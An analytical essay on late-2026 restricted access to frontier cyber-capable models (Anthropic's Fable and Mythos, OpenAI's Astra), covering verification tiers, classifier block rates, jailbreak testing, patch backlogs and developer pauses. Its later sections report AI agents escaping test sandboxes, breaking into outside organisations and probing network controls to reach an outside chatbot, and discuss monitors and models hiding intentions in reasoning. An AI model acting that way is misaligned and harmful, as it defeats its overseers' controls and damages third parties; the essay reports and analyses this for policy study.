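Anthropic did publish some evidence. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Researchers found a way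 round the filters soon after the launch, as news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* recounts. The American government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone until the end of June.

### How the line has moved since June

Anthropic has since let the public do more with each new version of Fable and let more people use Mythos. In August it gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's cyber abilities, partly through other companies' security products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) adds that Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers.

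The 5.1 versions followed in September, again as one model under two names. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained that the public could now use Fable to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Fable's classifiers still sent requests for penetration testing (a simulated attack on a system) and for scanning finished programs to Opus models. They also sent requests for life sciences research and development there, but false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions had fallen by 85% since June.

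Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within five months, it offered everyone a stronger model that could be used to find flaws but not to exploit them. This can help defenders, who can often repair a flaw in their own code without writing an exploit. But it can also help attackers, who may be able to use another tool to exploit the flaws they find.

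The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Three weeks later, it announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

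Anthropic had also claimed that cyber interventions fell by about 60% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Two such cuts would leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original number, or about one block for every six before. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different mixes of products. Part of the fall also came from permitting more, and fewer blocks do not by themselves show that the classifiers have become better at telling attackers from defenders.

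### Whole models and single abilities

OpenAI was already using a two-tier system by June, when Axios reported that the company was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work. OpenAI now runs a programme called Daybreak and treats GPT-6 Astra much as Anthropic treats Fable and Mythos. Customers can use Astra for ordinary work, but only users OpenAI has approved can use the most powerful cyber features.

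Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at launch. A restricted launch withholds the whole model from everyone outside the first group, as Project Glasswing did. It may be a safety measure, but companies also limit new models because they lack the computing capacity to serve everyone. Anthropic, for example, said it was bringing Fable 5 to subscribers in stages because of expected demand. A limited launch is weak evidence of caution unless the company explains what it fears and what would have to change before it lets others in.

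Anthropic has a separate scheme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the American government. Approved scientists can use Mythos with safeguards adapted to professional research, but the cyber safeguards stay on for them, just as the biology safeguards stay on for approved security teams. The scheme's purpose is also a little different. Security teams with early access can repair the flaws that an attacker would use, but few repairs in biology are that quick, so the biology programme mainly allows useful research to go ahead.

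| Model | What the general public cannot use | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The whole model | Project Glasswing partners |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Some abilities: offensive cyber work, most biology and chemistry | Glasswing partners for cyber; selected biology researchers to follow |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Some abilities: exploit writing, penetration testing, most biology research | Members of the two verification programmes |
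| GPT-6 Astra | Some abilities: the most powerful cyber features | Users approved by OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The whole model, at first | Google's first group of users |

Withholding a whole model is cruder than withholding single abilities but easier to enforce, since a person without an account cannot try to trick the classifier. It also denies everybody the model's harmless uses, which are most of them. Withholding single abilities keeps those uses available but relies on the classifier to recognise dangerous requests, however cleverly they are worded.

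The second approach also makes model names less informative. In the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known vulnerabilities when Anthropic switched off its safeguards, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Opus 5.5 is on general release and Mythos 5.1 was not, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Opus 5.5's dangerous ability. Anthropic's vetting scheme for security work began with Opus and Sonnet models, and the company added Mythos only in October.

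Another option is to offer a restricted model only inside a product with a narrow purpose. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without the vetting that direct access to the model requires.

### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's scheme for security work is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since 6 October. Anthropic has moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier. The terms in the table come from *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's guide for applicants, as it stood in early December.

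| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
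| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; each review involves the American government |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must prove their identity with a passport or similar document, describe their security work and accept the terms. They may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. In April, about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By December, an individual bug hunter with a paid subscription could apply to use one for defensive work only, and might hear back within two days.

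Anthropic's Red Team Access requires evidence of a professional record. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers documents it can verify independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

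These checks should stop most impostors. They are less useful against a real professional who has bad intentions or is under pressure from an employer or government. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) addresses part of this problem. When the company reviews an application, it considers whether the laws that apply to the applicant could force it to hand over access, and whether somebody might divert the model's abilities to other uses. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

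Applicants must also protect their own accounts, because a thief who takes over an approved account gets the approved user's access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires login methods that resist phishing, devices under the organisation's control and background checks on staff. API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use the model, must be replaced at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived ones. Anthropic can enforce some of these requirements automatically by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet them. For the background checks and device controls, it relies on the organisation's assurance.

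### Terms, screening and records

By default, an approved organisation may use the programme only for security work on its own code, products and infrastructure. It needs separate approval for each service or product it wants to offer customers. In a managed service, for instance, the firm's staff operate the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves. Without a rule like this, one approved company could resell access to thousands of unvetted people.

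Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Classifiers also still apply to approved users, and Anthropic adjusts them to the tier. Mythos is therefore filtered even for these users, although people often describe it as unfiltered.

A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, so Anthropic also monitors use across many requests. In June it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. It promised to use these records only for safety purposes and to log each time a staff member views them. Anthropic has limited the scheme on Amazon Bedrock because that cloud service does not yet support staff review of automated warnings.

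Many businesses object to a supplier holding their confidential data. Security teams have especially good reason to object, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws. To address this, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps the records in storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring runs on the records there, and the customer does any human review by default. This protects privacy, but the first person to investigate a suspicious pattern may work for the organisation under suspicion.

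In November this system was still in a private trial. Until it is generally available, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption while using the verification programme for internal work. Some approved users may therefore face weaker safeguards than the public and leave no stored record for Anthropic to search afterwards. Screening requests as they arrive can still catch an obvious attack, but a slow one would be harder to reconstruct.

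### Withdrawing access and widening it

The programme's terms allow Anthropic to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove organisations that serve customers without approval. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the two higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, an unusually automatic penalty for a voluntary measure.

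Broad discretion helps when the company has to act before it has proof, but it leaves a security firm that depends on Mythos with little protection against a mistaken decision. An applicant Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and can use the generally available models in the meantime.

Withdrawing a user's access blocks only future requests. If an approved user has already obtained an exploit or a list of flaws, closing the account does not retrieve it. So even though the company can cut anyone off, checking people beforehand and keeping records afterwards both matter.

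Finally, a scheme needs a way to decide when to let more people in. Anthropic's announcements contain three tests, and the company has changed how much weight it gives them over the year. In April, wider release depended on safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In June, the company gave priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source code and safety testers. Since the autumn, it has relied more on whether it can verify an applicant and whether the applicant's security is good enough.

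Access can also depend on an organisation's nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only American organisations could have it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the American government on access for others. The government is still involved in every new application for Specialized Access, though the former Glasswing partners did not need new approval for the models available at the time. Whether a hospital or power company outside the United States gets access may therefore depend on the American government as well as Anthropic.

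These considerations are sound, and Anthropic has explained each expansion of access when it happened, but it has not set a threshold in advance for the next one, such as a score its classifiers must reach or a share of known flaws that partners must first fix. The frameworks at least attempt to set such rules in advance for biological weapons.

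## How much protection does restricted access give?

Restricting access to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview is meant to give defenders time to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers get a comparable model. In May 2026, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and argued that Project Glasswing gave the most important defenders an "asymmetric advantage" in the meantime.

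The argument treats restricted access as temporary, so the restriction does not have to hold forever. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws and how long others take to catch up, and it shrinks if the wrong people get access early.

After the model finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then write and publish a repair (a patch). Until users install the patch, attackers can still use the flaw, and the published patch may show them where to look.

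### How many flaws have defenders repaired?

Companies that repair their own code have done best. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to check Firefox 150 and repaired the 271 vulnerabilities that turned up. Its earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had produced less than a tenth of that number. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000-plus serious flaws the Glasswing partners had repaired in total, but said it would publish details once the patches were widely installed.

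Microsoft, another partner, fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in September, about ten times the normal monthly load, and more than 1,400 in its October update. It credits AI bug-hunting for the volume, according to the 23 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), though Mythos may account for only some of it.

Anthropic itself scans open-source software and publishes running totals for this work, which cover other Claude models as well as Mythos. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list message that quoted the company's new dashboard. The November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

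| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public. Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released unannounced. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

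The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90 days on the May reports ran out in August. Even if every patch up to November had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, that would cover only about 40% of those reports. This comparison is rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Overload is a more convincing explanation. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so work on many of the unpatched ones has probably not started.

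Anthropic also has too few people to check all the flaws it finds. As of 8 October, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). It therefore launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. It also sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers, often at their request. Nearly two-thirds of the reports in the November total went out this way.

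This clears Anthropic's queue by moving the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34, concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Anthropic's headline accuracy figure is 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms judged to be real. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, and it does not cover the reports Anthropic sends out unchecked. Severity ratings also need caution. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looks at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical,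 while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Garrity also compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings. In early September the dashboard's count of patches was 421, but the ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed. In November the figures were 629 and 217. Some delay is expected because Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, usually about 45 days after a patch. But that window should have closed for all 421 of the September patches by November. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared.

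Mythos may still be good at finding flaws, and Garrity himself calls AI a valuable tool for it. One of his smaller findings supports the case for a head start. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same ones. Attackers presumably can too, so leaving findings in a queue is also risky.

Patches can also be slow to reach users. In mid-October, Linux maintainers fixed a flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that could let an attacker take over certain servers remotely without logging in. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. The 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) adds that one security researcher had already noticed what looked like people scanning the internet for exposed machines, although nobody had yet seen large-scale attacks.

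### How long does the head start last?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how far models can carry an attack on their own. One, The Last Ones, represents a small company network with about 20 machines and weak defences. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

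In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to gentic.news. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May the figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 in 10, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6 in 10.

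Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, Mythos Preview probably did not stay far ahead of other models for long. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI likewise saw the recent gains as not limited to one family of models.

A range score measures what a model can do, which may be much more than a stranger with an ordinary account can get it to do. AISI assessed GPT-5.5's safeguards separately. In a later test of OpenAI models in December, it switched the safeguards off and warned that the results did not reflect the public product. The 16 days therefore measure how long a comparable model took to go on general sale, and an attacker would still have had to get past OpenAI's protections.

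Open-weight models better indicate when attackers can work without any such protections. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and finding flaws in websites, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months, and it describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

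If that lag holds, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. This estimate is rough, and AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jump in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The evidence since July is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. But according to TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, less than four months after a model first completed it. In November, the research institute Epoch AI ranked another model, GLM-5.3, first among open-weight models on cyber tasks,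 6 to 7 months behind closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch uses a different measure from AISI's, but its estimate gives no sign that the lag has kept shrinking.

One success in ten may be enough for an attacker, who can try again after each failure. AISI put the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500. There may also be little to stop the attempts. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

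Meanwhile, closed models have become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder cyber range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no human defenders, that one of its protections was off, and that a configuration mistake by AISI gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

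Software checked with April's Mythos Preview may still contain flaws that a stronger model can find, so defenders need a new head start with each generation of models. Anthropic had been scanning open-source projects, including Linux, for months when OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws in October. Hackaday reports that in about ten days the model produced 948 working exploits, at roughly $1,279 each, that turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

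Some doubt that Mythos Preview gave defenders a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier rejected the claim that it finds vulnerabilities better than other models and called the project "a fantastic PR move". He has a point about finding flaws, since Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can already find large numbers of them. But Mozilla's results and AISI's ranges suggest that Mythos Preview was a real advance, especially at turning flaws into attacks, which is harder. If Schneier is right, though, attackers already had most of what they needed, and the restriction protected very little.

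### What is a head start worth? A worked example

According to the dashboard, the number of patches rose from 97 on 22 May to 629 on 2 November, an average of about 3.2 a day over 164 days. On 2 November, 4,458 of the 5,087 reported flaws were still unpatched.

Suppose Anthropic reported nothing more and maintainers continued at the same pace. The number still open when others reach the same capability would be 4,458 minus 3.2 for each day of the head start:

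| Head start | Flaws patched in that time | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days (Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5) | about 50 | about 4,410 |
| 4 months (AISI's shorter open-weight lag) | about 400 | about 4,060 |
| 7 months (AISI's longer open-weight lag) | about 690 | about 3,770 |

Even after seven months, about 85% of the flaws would still be open. Maintainers would have to work six to seven times as fast to close them all in that time. But Anthropic kept reporting flaws, adding about 21 a day over the same period, and the backlog roughly tripled.

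The count overstates the danger in some ways, because some of the reports are wrong, many of the flaws are minor, and maintainers appear to deal with the worst ones first. By May, they had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, compared with 6% of all reported flaws. The example understates the danger in other ways, because it counts every patch as installed and leaves out nearly 33,000 possible flaws that Anthropic has found but not reported.

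An unpatched flaw is also harmless until somebody exploits it, and attackers have so far exploited very few. Microsoft's count of vulnerabilities for the year passed 4,000 in October, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the American government's catalogue of those known to be under attack. This is only partly reassuring, because one likely reason for the low number is that writing exploits used to take scarce skill, which these models now supply cheaply.

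Companies that control their own code can patch much faster than the example suggests. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used its Claude Security product to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to businesses fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available. They were probably limited by staff time to make repairs, and access to Mythos would not have changed that.

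The head start therefore helps a company like Mozilla or Microsoft a lot, because it can fix a flaw and send users the update within weeks. It helps an open-source project with two overworked maintainers much less, unless someone also pays for the repairs. Anthropic has started to pay for repairs by funding open-source security groups, but judging by the November figures, the extra help has not been nearly enough.

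### How can the barrier fail?

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor himself, which helped the group get in, according to Fortune's account of the same report (2026).

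Bloomberg based its account on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. That offers some reassurance that the weights were safe, but it does not do much to protect the head start, because someone who can use the model does not need to steal it. Anthropic was fortunate that these users seem to have acted out of curiosity rather than criminal intent. The public did not know for two weeks that people outside the approved group were using the model.

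Stolen weights would be far worse, because Anthropic could neither cut off the thief's access nor screen the requests. No theft of Mythos weights is publicly known. But Anthropic has not promised to secure its weights against the most capable states, so theft deserves more attention than it gets in debates about whom to approve for access.

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the American government, has accused Moonshot AI of doing this to Anthropic, and according to The Decoder, the pattern of test results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports the allegation. If the allegation is true, any customer account could be used to copy a model, and how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones depends partly on how well developers detect such copying.

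The safeguards on generally released models also miss some dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its protections against hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still let about 1 in 12 through.

Users can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring may detect repeated ones. The company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The model's refusals are only one layer of protection, and a real attack needs many answers. Still, the calculation shows why a company cannot rely on refusals alone.

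Approved users are the hardest to guard against, because a request to attack a system looks much the same whether or not its owner has agreed. No confirmed case of an approved organisation misusing Mythos has become public. But by June, about 200 organisations had access or an offer of it, some with thousands of employees, and misuse would take only one dishonest or careless person. Tech Brew lists the Pentagon among the early participants. The American military attacks foreign networks as well as defending its own, so a rule that allows only defensive work depends heavily on the user's good faith.

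### Who pays for the restriction?

At first, Glasswing partners also had to keep their findings within the project, according to Quartz (2026). A bank that discovered a flaw in a product used by every other bank would not have been free to warn them all.

Anthropic relaxed this after about five weeks. In the week before 18 May, it began telling partners that they could disclose their involvement and share findings, tools, code and good practice as they saw fit. They can share these with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public if they follow the usual standards for responsible disclosure.

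Anthropic disputed that it had imposed silence on its partners. "There was never a specific Glasswing NDA [non-disclosure agreement]," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted by teiss. Anthropic said the agreements included confidentiality because the partners had asked for it at the outset, out of concern about exposing sensitive findings and about publicity for their involvement.

That is plausible, and some secrecy is necessary, because announcing a flaw before there is a patch helps attackers. But this only justifies secrecy about unpatched flaws, and the first terms seem to have also restricted sharing general lessons about how to use the model well. The project was also Anthropic's, and the company had presented it as a way to secure software that everybody depends on, so it had good grounds to refuse the partners a blanket secrecy rule even if they wanted one.

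Organisations outside the project benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they also get extra work. Administrators had to test and install Microsoft's 1,400 October fixes whether or not their employer had access to Mythos. A small hospital with one IT manager would struggle to keep up. It also could not use Mythos Preview to check its own unusual or outdated software, which no partner had any reason to examine.

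Early access had commercial value for the partners. Several of them sell security products and could learn what the new models do before smaller competitors could. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which benefited the bank but had little to do with fixing the world's software. Anthropic has responded to the inequality by offering outsiders an alternative to early access. In May it made the instructions and tools that it and its partners had developed available on request to qualifying customers, for use with its public models. It said that as many organisations as possible urgently needed to strengthen their defences.

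Restricting access also brought Anthropic publicity. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes the suspicion that the company's caution was at least partly marketing, and saying a product is too powerful to sell is good advertising. Still, Anthropic went without general sales of its best model for 63 days, from the announcement on 7 April to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, while OpenAI sold a model with similar scores for most of that time. Those lost sales are reasonable evidence that Anthropic believed the danger was real.

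## What restrains a company's own use of an unreleased model?

Keeping a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of the company, dates the four months from February to June. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so it had apparently had the model for about two months by then.

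Internal use carried little danger when models only answered questions. Developers now train and test agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They do much of this in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. In a hacking test, the developer tells the model to attack a practice target, often with its usual safeguards switched off to measure its full abilities. If a flaw in the sandbox lets the model reach outside systems, it may attack a real target.

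The safety frameworks mostly tie their safeguards to release, although OpenAI's Critical level also requires them during development. OpenAI had learned from experience that models can also pose risks before release. In August 2026, it acknowledged that building and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as their abilities increase, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

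### Break-ins during the developers' own work

In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

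OpenAI already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not used them in this test because it underestimated the system, according to 杨's article *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* on a Chinese financial news site. A more advanced safeguard would not have helped if the company had also judged it unnecessary.

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which the company declined to name. Three victims in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, but developers run so many tests that even rare break-ins can harm real organisations. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them had obtained administrator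 access and changed system settings, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

In May, Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

These are the best-known of many cases. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

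### Incidents in other people's tests

KTVU names an outside tester only in Meta's case, not in Anthropic's or Google's. Irregular, a security startup, was assessing the hacking abilities of Meta's Muse model when what Meta called a "misconfiguration" let the model reach the internet. Muse then broke into another company.

Britain's AI Security Institute also logged 19 unsanctioned actions by models in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 responsible for 17 of the actions. These figures deserve some caution because they come from Freedom Bunker, whose article is hostile to Anthropic. If they are right, models did something unsanctioned in about 1 run in 12, far more often than in Anthropic's review, but an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in at a real organisation. Mythos 5 was also no longer unreleased by the time of these tests, because approved organisations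 had been using it since June.

Who runs a test matters because a developer can directly fix only its own systems. OpenAI can repair a leak in its own sandbox or stop training, but when a contractor's sandbox leaks, the developer has to inspect the contractor's arrangements or stop sending it models. A promise about internal use that covers only the company's own computers would not have covered the Meta case.

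### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a series of pauses, most of which applied to particular stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Accidents are more likely in RL because the model takes actions, often with tools. Inference means running a trained model for any purpose.

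| Restraint | Trigger | Length | What could continue | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: RL training of models intended for release | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | An announcement on 18 August, after training had resumed |
| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during training | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Work outside a loosely defined scope | The start, announced on 25 September; the end, announced on 23 October |
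| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | Work on later versions | That the model was not on sale |
| Anthropic, August: external cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Followed the break-ins disclosed in July | Several weeks | Less risky training | An announcement on 31 August |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Open-ended | Sale of existing models | Whether a new model goes on sale |
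| Anthropic, November: full internal use of one frontier model | Need for more testing and stronger controls | While that work continued | Limited internal use | Only Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of the next model | No incident; a wish to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller-scale research | Only Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic, November: use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | The end of the model's training | 14 days, as a trial | Safety, security and alignment work | Only Anthropic's account |

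In every case, the company that imposed the restraint could also end it. No regulator or outside evaluator had to agree.

### OpenAI's August pause and what followed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later introduced a narrower, more secure way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them restart.

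OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that no single event had prompted the pause, but that models were improving faster than researchers had expected and several observations had shown them to be misaligned to varying degrees. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, to collect more evidence that the model would behave, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

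OpenAI also kept much of the work on Astra suspended when ordinary training resumed, and gave no timetable for restarting it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is sensible because a pause that also stops safety research delays the work needed to end the pause.

The most specific new rule set a deadline for staff to respond to alerts. OpenAI's monitoring system examines a model's internal activity and tool use, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule covers all RL training and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable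 as Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the inference being monitored. That is a substantial burden for a company short of computing capacity, and better evidence of commitment than a general statement about safety. However, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a monitored model can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning.

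### OpenAI's September pause

About a month after OpenAI announced these rules, an agent in training got around its controls. On 20 September, it was doing an exercise in finding obscure information without internet access. When its searches produced nothing conclusive, it began probing the network restrictions and eventually reached an outside chatbot. It sent the chatbot a trivial question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task.

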